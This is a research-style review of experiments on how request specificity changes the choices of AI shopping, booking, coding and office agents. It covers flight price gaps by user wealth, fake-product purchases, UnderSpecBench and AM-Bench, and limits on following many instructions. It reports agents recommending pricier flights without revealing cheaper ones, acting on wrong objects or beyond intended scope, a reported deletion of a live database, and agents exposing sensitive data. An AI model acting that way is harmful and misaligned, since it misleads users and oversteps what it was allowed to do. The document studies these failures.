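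For a limited set of exploratory tests, Lin suggests the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls the expected proportion of false findings among the significant results. It compares the third p-value with 3 × 0.05/4 = 0.0375, so the brand would pass as well. Telling 30% from 45% with 80% power at Holm's stricter first threshold takes about 227 runs per request instead of 160.

These corrections work only if the researcher counts every test, including the ones that came to nothing. Runs are cheap, so it is easy to try another paraphrase or another model until something turns up. A plan registered before the main runs should specify:

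- the hypotheses and the main outcome, such as "deleting 'black' lowers the share of $90 purchases"
- the order in which a cumulative ladder removes constraints
- the number of tasks and runs, and the rule for stopping
- the treatment of questions, refusals and failures
- the reasons for excluding a run, such as a page that didn't load

Exclusions should depend on faults in the environment, not on what the agent bought. The stopping rule matters because a researcher who checks the results after every 20 runs and stops as soon as they are significant will get false positives far more than 5% of the time.

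A plan still leaves room to follow up a surprise. When the main results of *The Delegation Blind Spot* were inconclusive, the researchers designed another test, fixed its details before making the new calls and labelled it exploratory. In a ladder experiment, researchers could follow up an unexpected effect of colour on brand in the same way, with new runs.

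## What have graded requests shown about shopping and booking agents?

Making a request more specific changes agents' choices a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others. It matters most when product information is hard to get, or when the agent knows something about the user that suggests a different choice. Some models respond to specificity far more than others. Extra instructions can also make choices worse. In one case, agents asked for the best value bought an obvious fake more often than agents without that instruction.

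Four experiments provide most of the evidence, and each covers part of a ladder:

| What the agents chose | Requests compared | What else varied | What a complete ladder would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, health insurance and PhD programmes | Neutral, cheap, high quality, price cap | The user's profile and the agent's access to it | Requests that gain or lose one constraint at a time |
| Coffee | Vague goal, specific goal | The cost of inspecting products | Rungs between the two goals |
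| Pairs of products from an online shop | No profile, or a sentence about the user's priorities | Prices, ratings and persuasive messages | Constraints that rule products out |
| Christmas presents | No preference, the very best, the best value | Whether the shelf included a fake | A request without a budget |

### The cheapest flight for a wealthy user

Priyanshu and colleagues ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models. In the flight task, the agents searched a fixed list of 200 invented flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five. The researchers recorded the average price of those five. They did the same with 200 health insurance plans and 200 PhD programmes in computer science.

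The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex. Their profiles covered every combination of five facts with two values each: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The wealth gap is the average price recommended to the 16 users with healthy finances minus the average for the 16 with poor finances. Each user made four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Flights | Insurance | PhD programmes |
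|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Find me a flight" | "Find me a plan" | "Help me find programs" |
| Cheap | "Find the cheapest" | "Cheapest covering basics" | "Funded, highest acceptance" |
| Quality | "Most comfortable" | "Best coverage regardless" | "Highest-ranked regardless" |
| Limit | "Under $200" | "Under $220/month" | "Full funding" |

The flight requests come closest to forming a ladder. "Cheapest covering basics" adds a coverage requirement, and "Funded, highest acceptance" asks for two things, so a researcher couldn't attribute a change in those choices to price alone.

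Before each request, the user made a remark such as "I need to make a decision soon". These remarks explained at most 0.2% of the variation in recommended prices, whereas the profiles explained up to 37%.

For three of the models, the flight gaps were:

| Model | Average gap over the four requests | Gap for "Find the cheapest" | Implied average for the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $208 | $167 |
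| GPT-5 | $107 | $21 | $136 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $20 | $257 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that both sets of figures come from runs in which the agent could look up the whole profile and that each request had about the same number of valid runs.

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The same request seems to have removed most of the gap for GPT-5 and Opus. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that stated preferences have relatively little effect, while a numerical limit brings the gap close to zero for most capable models. Their conclusion about stated preferences fits Gemini much better than it fits GPT-5 or Opus. They also single out Gemini because the numerical limit didn't eliminate its gap.

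The limit reduces the gap partly because it restricts the price range. An agent that obeys "Under $200" can recommend only flights from $91 to $200, so its gap can't exceed $109, however strongly the user's wealth influences its recommendations. The limit may only hide that influence. Adding a rung with a $600 limit would help test this, because the wider price range would allow a larger gap.

The comparison also shows that bits can be a misleading measure of how tightly a request constrains an agent. The researchers set the price limit at the 25th percentile, so about 50 of the 200 flights qualify and the request has a specificity of 2 bits. A request for the five cheapest flights, taken literally, has a specificity of log₂(200/5), or 5.3 bits. Yet under that request, the flights Gemini gave wealthy users averaged well above $200. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may read "cheapest"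 as cheap for someone with this user's money. A dollar limit is harder to interpret that way.

Averaging the prices of five recommendations could exaggerate the problem. A wealthy user might see the $91 flight first, followed by four alternatives at about $397, and the average would still be $336. That would be a much smaller failure than leaving out the $91 flight. However, Priyanshu and colleagues report that the agents mostly offered more expensive flights without revealing that a cheaper one existed, which counts against this explanation. The price of the top recommendation alone would better show what the agent would have bought.

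Agents can also miss a budget by spending too little. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 tasks in which they filled a shopping basket within a budget. When the request stated a maximum, 85% of the baskets complied, and when it gave an explicit range, 87% did. When it said "around" some amount, only 49% fell within the accepted range, often because the agent spent too little.

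The agents met explicit ranges about as often as they met maximums, even though any small total satisfies a maximum and a range also sets a minimum. So they could generally reach a minimum when the request stated one, and they seem to have treated "around $100" as "up to $100". A researcher who used "around $100" as a looser version of "$90 to $110" might therefore change the total the agent aims for as well as how much freedom it has.

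### When the agent can look up the user

"Find me a flight" doesn't specify a price, but an agent with access to the user's finances can use them to choose a price level. Priyanshu and colleagues compared recommendations under this neutral request with those from agents that knew nothing about the user. Access to personal information raised the price percentile of wealthy users' recommendations by 35.9 points and lowered that of poor users' recommendations by 2.4 points, a change within the margin of error.

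The agents therefore treated an unknown user much like a poor one. This fits other shopping experiments, in which agents chose cheap options by default. It suggests that an agent given only a goal chooses thriftily only while it knows nothing about the user's finances. A connected profile or inbox can reveal those finances, so an experimenter who leaves one connected hasn't left the price unspecified.

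The researchers also hid one fact at a time from the agents. This is leave-one-out removal applied to the profile instead of the request. The flight gaps, averaged over all four requests, changed as follows:

| Fact hidden | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $107 | $177 | $198 |
| Finances | −$11 | $17 | $4 |
| Job | $117 | $197 | $224 |
| Health | $92 | $155 | $176 |
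| Life events | $113 | $178 | $214 |
| Neighbourhood | $119 | $178 | $214 |

Hiding the user's job widened the flight gap for 12 of the 13 models. The increases were mostly modest, although GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. That is one of more than a hundred comparisons, so chance may have inflated it. The evidence that the gap widens is stronger than the evidence for how much, because so many models show the same direction. But hiding the user's health narrowed the flight gap for 10 of the 13.

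This resembles masking. Half of the users with healthy finances had an hourly or entry-level job, which suggests a smaller budget. An agent that sees both facts might choose a mid-priced flight. When the job is hidden, nothing else in the profile contradicts the healthy finances as directly, and the agent recommends a more expensive flight.

The results with emails fit the same explanation. In some runs the agents had no profile and had to infer the user's circumstances from an inbox of ten emails, two about each fact. Opus had a flight gap of $59 with access to the whole inbox and $248 when it could open only two emails. Gemini's gap rose from $91 to $175 under the same restriction, and in 97% of those runs it opened the two emails about money. The other eight emails would have diluted that information.

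The experiment's design guarantees the near-zero gaps in the finances row. The profiles cover every combination of traits, so each mix of job, health, life events and neighbourhood appears once among the wealthy users and once among the poor ones. When finances are hidden, the agent therefore sees the same 16 profiles in both groups. Even an agent that chose flights entirely by job title would have a gap of about zero.

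Comparing users in senior and junior jobs, using only the runs with finances hidden, could show whether agents use jobs as a proxy for finances. Wealth and job titles usually go together outside the experiment, so hiding a bank balance might leave much of the gap in place.

### When product information costs money

In Tool-Lab, charging a simulated $10 per inspection made agents less likely to choose the coffee with the lowest unit price. As Market Business News reports, the share of sessions in which they chose it fell from 94% to 83% under the specific goal and from 89% to 29% under the vague one. The interaction is:

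(29 − 89) − (83 − 94) = −60 + 11 = −49 points

The charge therefore lowered the share by 49 points more under the vague goal than under the specific one.

Some of these results are close to 100%, so comparing the odds is also useful. The charge cut the odds of choosing the lowest unit price to about a third under the specific goal and to about a twentieth under the vague one. The interaction is large whether measured in percentages or odds, although both calculations average over eight models whose results differed.

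Skipping an inspection can be reasonable. Suppose one bag of coffee costs $12 for 12 ounces and another costs $14 for 16 ounces. The larger bag is cheaper by 12.5 cents an ounce, or $2 over the whole bag, but learning both weights would cost $20. If the user has to pay for inspections, an agent with a vague goal might serve them better by picking a bag without inspecting either. An agent told to find the lowest price per weight still has a reason to pay, because the user asked for that.

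The specific goal also both describes what the user wants and indicates that the agent needs the weight. An extra condition could separate these effects by adding "check the price and weight of every bag" to the vague goal. If the agents then chose the lowest unit price almost as often as under the specific goal, the main problem with the vague goal would be that it didn't specify what to look up. If they collected the weights and still bought something else, they would have understood the goal differently.

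Tool-Lab can support this kind of test because it logs which details the agent requests as well as what it buys. On an ordinary page, an agent may see the weight and ignore it, and the purchase alone wouldn't show that.

Agents may also stop searching early even when inspecting more options carries no penalty. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that GPT-4o finished tasks with a stated user value in an average of 2.6 steps when the page had promotional badges and 5.86 when it didn't. Only some of the tasks had badges, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. But a badge could plausibly lead an agent to stop early, and a vague request would give it little reason to keep looking.

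### One sentence about the user's priorities

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* used its page-editing tool, ABxLab, to test how a sentence about the user changes an agent's choice. When the agent opens a page, the tool can change a price or rating or add a message below the product's name. According to the MIT Media Lab, researchers can therefore run controlled tests on an existing site instead of building one.

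In the main experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the basket within ten actions. The products came from the same category, their ratings were within ten points of each other on a 100-point scale, and their prices were no more than 50% apart. The added messages included "This product is a best seller!" and "This product is a limited edition". The researchers tested 17 models and also paid 30 people to make 50 choices each.

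For the human shoppers, being the cheaper product changed the chance of purchase by 9.4 percentage points, and a persuasive message changed it by 9.9. A better rating changed it by 5 points, and the order of the products changed it by 4. The largest effects on agents were more than 90 points.

This comparison probably overstates how much an agent's behavior differs from an individual person's. If 55 people in 100 always bought the cheaper product and the other 45 always bought the more expensive one, price would shift the group's choices by only 10 points, even though every person followed a rigid rule. Repeated runs of one model don't average over different people's tastes. Most of the models also ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a slight preference look stronger.

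Percentages also don't show how much an effect is worth in money. A message might sway nearly every choice between equally priced products, yet a one-dollar discount on the other product could outweigh it. Buecheler and colleagues therefore convert the effect of each message into a price difference. In 113,472 trials with seven models, they found that different models responded to different messages. Researchers could measure constraints the same way, for example by testing how much more an agent will spend on black headphones once the request says that the user would like black.

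For six of the models, the ABxLab experiments added a sentence about the user:

| Attribute | Sentence meant to reduce its effect | Sentence meant to increase its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The user "doesn't put much stock in what other customers think" | The user "values highly-rated products" |
| Price | The user "is willing to pay more for a better product" | The user "is on a tight budget" |
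| Expert recommendation | The user "doesn't trust recommendations from experts" | The user "highly values recommendations from experts" |

Counting the version with no profile, each attribute has three grades: it matters less, it isn't mentioned, or it matters more. None of the sentences rules out either product, so every version has a specificity of 0 bits. The versions could still change which product the agent buys.

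Some of the sentences affect more than their intended attribute. "Willing to pay more for a better product" plays down price but also draws attention to quality, so it might increase the effect of ratings. A user who doesn't care what other customers think has a reason to ignore best-seller messages as well as ratings. Similarly, a statement about price sensitivity in ACES weakened the effect of ratings. To detect these side effects, a researcher would have to measure the effect of every attribute under every sentence.

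The experiment also included a combined profile, in which the user had a tight budget and valued high ratings. With the two single-preference profiles and the version with no profile, it covers every combination of the two preferences. This small factorial design can reveal masking, where one preference hides the effect of the other. An agent that treats a tight budget as a rule will buy the cheaper product whether or not the profile mentions ratings. The sentence about ratings would then seem to have no effect in the combined profile, although it might change many choices by itself.

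However, the budget always comes first in the combined sentence. In other experiments, agents favoured the preference listed first, so a second version with the ratings first would make the test more reliable.

### Why "best value" led to worse purchases

Search Engine Journal reports that in Manić's Christmas shopping test, purchases of the fake rose from 19% to 40% when the request was for the very best, and to 53% when it was for the best value.

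Most listings on a shelf differed from the rest in one feature, such as a higher rating or a lower price. The fake had a perfect rating and cost between a fifth and a quarter as much as the others. For example, the fake scented candle cost $6, while the real ones cost $24 to $40.

On the shelves without a fake, the listing with a genuinely lower price received 16% of purchases, second to the highest-rated listing. The fake beat the lower-priced listing on price and the highest-rated one on rating.

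"The very best" directs the agent towards ratings, where the fake leads by a tenth of a star. Its lead is much larger when the request is for "the best value", which directs the agent towards ratings and price together. At 5.0 stars for $6, the fake candle offers 0.83 stars per dollar, compared with 0.20 for a $24 candle with 4.9 stars. The request with no preference doesn't direct the agent towards either number, so an agent is freer to pick something ordinary. This would explain the order of the three results, although the test didn't measure how the agents weighed the numbers.

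The user also wants the candle to be real, but none of the requests includes this requirement. Adding "best value" therefore makes the agent focus more on figures that a dishonest seller can invent, without making it check them, so it serves the user worse even though it follows the request more closely.

The fake was within the stated budget, so a measure of how often agents meet every constraint would have counted these purchases as successes. A ladder that includes words such as "best" needs a separate measure of whether the user would accept the product. It could also include a rung that states the missing requirement, such as "from a seller with a believable price". If that request removed the effect of "best value", the agents could probably recognise the fake but had given the warning signs too little weight.

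There is some evidence that the agents could recognise the fake. In 315 runs, an agent wrote that a deal looked suspicious, but in 137 of those (43%) it bought the fake anyway. That rate is no lower than the 37% for all runs that included a fake, although the two figures cover different mixes of models because some models hide their reasoning. The agents could also ask the user a question, but in those 315 runs they did so ten times, always about the size of the slippers.

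Agents also bought the fake more often when it was the first listing (65% of runs) than when it was anywhere else (34%). Each listing appeared first equally often, so position is unlikely to explain the differences between the requests.

Each combination of model, present and request had 20 runs. The gap between 19% and 53% is too large to be chance on these shelves, but six presents are a small sample of shopping tasks.

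### How much depends on the model

Claude Opus never bought the fake, so it contributed nothing to the differences between the requests. Without it, the three shares are 21%, 45% and 60%. In Search Engine Journal's breakdown by model, the most capable model from each company bought the fake least often: 0% for Claude Opus, 16% for Gemini 4 Argon and 22% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The middle models from Google and OpenAI bought it more often than those companies' fast, cheap ones, so capability was a poor guide below the top models.

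In the flight experiment, more capable models often did worse. Priyanshu and colleagues found that the gap rose from $13 for GPT-5-nano to $74 for GPT-5-mini and $107 for GPT-5, but was $92 for the newer GPT-5.5. A lack of information doesn't explain GPT-5-nano's small gap, since the model looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs. Qwen3.5-9B looked them up about as often, in 95% of runs, but had a gap of $138.

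The models mostly recommended expensive options to the same users. Across the profiles, the average prices recommended by the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families had correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. A result from one model may therefore be a reasonable guide to the direction of an effect in another, but a poor guide to its size.

Models also differ in how much they search before choosing. In *ComboShoppingBench*, configurations averaged between 2.3 and 10.3 rounds of tool use, and turning on a model's thinking mode sometimes lowered that number. In their study of search rankings, Wadi and Ma found that products in the middle of the list could be at a disadvantage, and that higher reasoning effort reduced this disadvantage for every model that showed it. An agent's settings can therefore change which products it considers when a request is vague.

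None of these experiments varied the request, the cost of information and the agent's knowledge of the user together. In the headphone shop, a researcher could cross "Buy headphones" and "Buy headphones under $50" with free or costly inspection, and with a wealthy profile or none, for eight conditions per model. The $50 limit may change few purchases when inspection is free and the agent knows nothing about the user, because many agents would buy a $40 pair anyway. With a wealthy profile, the limit might change most purchases.

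## What has removing information shown in coding and office tasks?

Agents in coding and office tasks usually carry on when a request leaves something out, and the kind of error depends on what is missing. If the request doesn't identify what to change, they often change the wrong thing. If it omits a rule, they tend to finish the job and break the rule. Stating everything also causes problems, because models follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows.

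Experiments in these fields vary requests more systematically than the shopping experiments do. *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025), for example, arranges programming prompts from minimal to fully detailed and measures how often a model's first attempt works. The prompts form a partial order, which means that some of them can't be ranked against each other. Similarly, "Buy black headphones" and "Buy over-ear headphones" can't be ranked because each contains a detail that the other lacks. However, most of these experiments score agents against one intended answer, whereas "Buy headphones" has 16 acceptable answers.

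### When the target is vague

Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, where vague instructions can be harmful. In 2026, an agent working on a test system at PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups, which disrupted the car rental businesses that relied on them.

The benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches from a code repository or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 requests, one for every combination of these levels:

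| What varies | Levels | First level | Last level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 4 | States the action in full | Gives little context and hints at a live system |
| Target | 4 | Names one object | Uses a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects |
| Blast radius | 2 | A mistake would stay contained | A mistake would spread to other people and be irreversible |

A script rebuilt the task's files and services before every run, and the agents could act without asking permission. Another program compared the system before and after each run, and counted the run as a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action on the right object and did nothing more. Ji and colleagues tested five pairings of a model with a harness, the software that gives a model its context and tools. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small.

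Among the runs in which the agent acted, the results changed as follows from the first level to the last:

| What varies | Safe success | Acted on a wrong object | Exceeded the intended scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| Intent | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

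Agents also acted less often when the target was vague, in 59.5% of runs at the last level compared with 70.9% at the first. Leaving out the runs in which they didn't act can't explain the drop in safe success. About 48% of all runs at the first level were safe successes. At the last level, at most 46% would have been, even if the agent would have succeeded safely in every run where it held back.

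Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Suppose a repository has five old branches and the user wants to delete one. The instruction "Delete the old one" fits all five, so an agent that picks one at random will be right 20% of the time, however capable it is. To learn about an agent's default, the researcher would need to know which branch it deleted and how many fit the instruction.

The results for intent are harder to interpret because the later levels both remove context and add cues that suggest a live system. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the OpenCode harness acted in 61% of runs at the second level, 31% at the third and 41% at the fourth. Losing information wouldn't obviously cause the rise from the third level to the fourth, so the added cues may have mattered. Testing every combination of context and cues would separate their effects.

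Both blast-radius levels describe the consequences of a mistake, so neither removes information. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when told a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when told it would spread. The warning may have been too weak to matter, because an agent that inspected the files would have found the same environment under both requests. A similar test in the headphone shop would add "they can't be returned" to a request and check whether the agent compares more headphones or asks a question.

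How often agents exceeded the intended scope also depended on the task. They did so in 14% of runs on tasks such as closing issues in a work tracker, but in 77% of runs on tasks involving shared infrastructure, where changing one setting can affect many systems.

### When agents ask, refuse or stop

The summary of UnderSpecBench reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs broke at least one boundary. That range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, it is 27.0% to 46.3%:

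| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped, of runs that acted | Overstepped, of all runs | Asked | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 58% | 28% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 56% | 27% | 45% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 56% | 32% | 11% | 26% | 3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 68% | 33% | 32% | 19% | 0% |
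| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 56% | 46% | 2% | 4% | 0% |

Which agent looks most dangerous depends on the denominator. DeepSeek-v4 is among the best of the five agents if we count only the runs in which the agent acted, but it did the most damage overall because it rarely refrained from acting.

An agent counted as deferring if it stopped after a plan, an analysis or a trial run without changing anything. A language model sorted the runs in which the agent took no action into these categories. A person checked 100 of those runs, agreed with 85 of the model's labels and found seven others unclear.

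Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but making the intent vaguer had a less regular effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked questions in 30% of runs at the first level of intent, 63% at the third and 50% at the fourth. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily ask about a missing target, for example which branch the user means, but has nothing specific to ask about when the intent is very vague.

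The harness also affects how often a model asks the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 11% in OpenCode. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking a more obvious option. A ladder experiment should therefore report whether its harness includes a tool for asking the user.

### Missing goals, context and rules

AM-Bench distinguishes failing to finish a task from breaking a rule. Each of its 48 tasks has a full request and six variants. Huang and colleagues ran every request three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

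Completion means the agent produced the required result by the required steps. Compliance means it broke none of the rules in the full request, including any missing from the variant it received. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, so the number used is a rough measure of how much work the agent did.

| Request | Completion | Compliance | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
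| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 107,000 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 127,000 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 120,000 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 181,000 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 166,000 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 126,000 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 138,000 |

Unclear goals reduced task completion the most, and unclear context added the most work. Unclear constraints led agents to break rules, but they still finished about as often as before.

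Some failures were almost inevitable. In one task, the full request is for the number of lines in a file. The version without a goal includes the file's name and some restrictions, but not what to do with the file. An agent might reasonably summarise the file or ask the user what to do, but only submitting a line count would complete the task.

When the goal was missing, the median run used fewer tokens than with the full request (58,000 instead of 74,000), but one run in ten used more than 289,000, up from 195,000. Some agents probably stopped early to ask, while others kept looking for something to do. This split can't be seen in the average number of tokens. A ladder experiment that reported only the average number of steps could miss a similar split between quick purchases and long searches.

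Agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal, 15.6% with missing context and 4.9% with missing constraints. An agent can easily notice a missing goal, but a request with a missing constraint still looks complete. "Buy headphones" also looks complete, so a shopping agent may have little reason to ask about colour.

Some versions differed in more than the request. In the scheduling task, where the researchers deleted a ban and added an invitation to use validation material, they also rewrote the tool descriptions. In the full version, they described one tool as exposing private information that the agent doesn't need. In the version with an ambiguous constraint, they described the same tool as a way to confirm "final submission boundaries". In the version with no constraint, they left out both the private information and the fact that the agent doesn't need it.

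The combined effect could be very large. On 33 tasks where the restricted tools were available throughout, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with the full request and in 98 of 99 with missing constraints. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the missing ban from the effects of the new descriptions and the invitation.

Good results with the full request didn't predict good results when information was removed. GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the two best success rates with the full request, 84%, but averaged only 17% over the six variants, the second worst of the five models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the worst with the full request and the best when the goal was missing. The models' average ranking didn't change when each agent that asked a question was given credit for its results with the full request, so a greater willingness to ask doesn't explain the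 pattern. In a shop, too, an agent's success with the full request tests whether it can find the right product and may reveal little about what it buys when several products would satisfy the request.

### Requirements that nobody stated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied the standing instructions that developers write for an AI application. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. The requirements included warning travellers about bad weather and avoiding special characters. Each prompt left out ten of its task's requirements, and a program or a language model checked the answers against all 20.

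Leaving out a requirement lowered the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. That rate was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as the weather warning.

Yang and colleagues describe this as guessing, though a model may avoid special characters simply because that is its default. How often defaults match what a developer wants depends on the list of requirements. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the figure was 25.1% instead of 41.1%.

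The researchers arranged the 20 requirements in a circle and put ten in a row in each prompt, so every requirement appears in exactly half of the prompts. But each prompt also contains exactly one of any two requirements that sit opposite each other on the circle, so the effect of stating one can't be separated from the effect of omitting the other. This probably changes the averages very little, since most pairs of requirements don't affect each other much. Choosing a random set for each prompt would avoid the problem.

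Compliance with unstated requirements was also more likely to drop sharply when a company updated its model. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that were easy to skim.

Chance alone would rarely cause such large drops. Each prompt had 100 test examples, so if the two sets of answers were independent, even the success rate on a requirement that a model met half the time would fall by more than 20 points in only about one comparison in 400. The products Gemini 2.5 Flash chose most often also changed after an update, so researchers should measure defaults again for each new model version.

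### Why the full request isn't a clean reference

Stating every requirement, instead of leaving some to the model's defaults, can lead models to miss more of the stated requirements. When a prompt stated only one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When the prompt stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%.

Some requirements conflict. Yang and colleagues found that stating one requirement lowered compliance with another by more than five points in about 11% of pairs. For example, asking for a beginner-friendly explanation made models less likely to describe error handling. Other drops have no obvious cause. GPT-4o became 81 points less likely to use analogies and examples when the prompt contained 19 requirements instead of one. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to models' limited ability to follow many instructions. The list for explaining code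 also includes a 500-word limit, so an answer may leave out an analogy to make room for something else.

Shorter prompts sometimes worked better. In one study, a search procedure chose which of 20 requirements to state to Llama 3.3, and the model's answers were scored on all 20. The selected prompts were 41% to 45% shorter than prompts that stated 19 requirements, and average compliance was 3.8% higher, partly because the model followed some of the omitted requirements anyway.

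This complicates leave-one-out removal. Suppose a long headphone request includes "black" and "Lorvane", and the agent buys a Lorvane pair in 90% of runs. When the researcher deletes "black", Lorvane's share rises to 97%. The rise may be spill-over from colour to brand, or the agent may have overlooked the brand less often because it had one fewer instruction to follow. The researcher can test which by deleting a placebo such as "wireless" instead. If Lorvane's share rises just as much, the length of the list is the likelier cause.

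Overload can also hide the effect of removing a detail. If the agent already ignores "black" in a fifth of its runs with the full request, deleting the word will change fewer purchases than deleting it from a shorter request would. Researchers should publish how often the agent meets each constraint at the top of the ladder and include the failures in their analysis. Even with complete information, the agents in AM-Bench succeeded in 76.5% of runs. A model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on 85% of tasks, but in all three on 67%.

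The number of constraints a model can handle depends heavily on what they require. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models up to 12 constraints on a piece of writing, such as avoiding a certain letter or using exactly three paragraphs. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer. Failures on different constraints were almost independent, so a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time will meet all seven only about 48% of the time.

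*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) used much simpler rules, each of which replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a far older and weaker model than GPT-5.5, could handle about 37 of them while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The two measures differ, because a model with that success rate would get 37 independent replacements all right only about 15% of the time. Even so, the number of instructions alone is a poor measure of how demanding a request is.

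Four constraints on headphones are probably among the easier kinds to follow, because an agent can check colour, fit, brand and rating one at a time. A writer told to avoid a letter has to keep avoiding it until the last sentence. Vasileva found that as constraints were added, compliance fell most for those that require this kind of continuous attention and hardly fell for simple yes-or-no decisions. A long shopping request could still cause trouble, since nearly all models tested in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) complied less when a prompt had more than 15 constraints.

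The evidence on constraint order is mixed. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, most models followed constraints near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better with later ones. Vasileva found almost no effect of position. This is another reason to randomise the order.

Conflicts between instructions are easier to prevent in shopping tasks, because researchers can check before the experiment starts that at least one product meets every constraint. This check won't detect conflicts caused by instructions about how to answer. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and broke four of them by obeying another that asked for JSON, a structured data format. A shopping request shouldn't include formatting rules unless the agent needs them to make the purchase.

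### Choices with no correct answer

The success rates in UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench don't apply to a shopping ladder, where several products can satisfy the same request. The 8.6% rate of safe success with vague targets is therefore not an estimate of how much a shopping agent's choices will change.

The methods carry over better. Fixed environments, slots and complete sets of combinations work whether or not there is a correct answer, and so do separate counts of questions, refusals and deferrals. Yang and colleagues' checks are also close to what a ladder needs, because they measure how often a property appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it. However, a travel answer can mention both visas and the weather, whereas a shopper who wants one pair of headphones has to choose between black and white. Preferences in a shop can therefore conflict even when the agent has no trouble following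 instructions.

Some coding experiments study choices without marking one option as correct. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) gives models programming tasks that don't name a language and records which one they use. For some projects, the researchers chose requirements that make Python a poor fit, so that a model's usual choice would compete with a better option. They collected 100 answers per project from each model and compared the distributions. A shop could similarly offer a much better pair for a dollar more to an agent that usually buys the cheapest one.

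*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) comes closest to separating an agent's default from the effect of a cue in its environment. Coding agents add a feature to an existing program, and the request leaves open a detail such as whether to return an ID as a number or as text. The researchers first remove all the existing files that could serve as examples, run each agent several times on fresh copies, and record what it chooses. All four models returned numbers. In later stages, the researchers add examples to the program or guidance to the request and measure how far each moves the agent from its earlier choice. The equivalent in a shop would be to start with a page without badges, then add a badge in one condition and a stated preference in another.

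The study counts an option as an agent's default if the agent chooses it in more than half of its sessions. That rule is too generous for a small experiment. With two options and ten sessions, an agent choosing at random would appear to have a default about 75% of the time, and with an odd number of sessions it always would. A researcher who reports the share, with a margin of error, can distinguish an agent that picks white in six runs out of ten from one that picks it every time.
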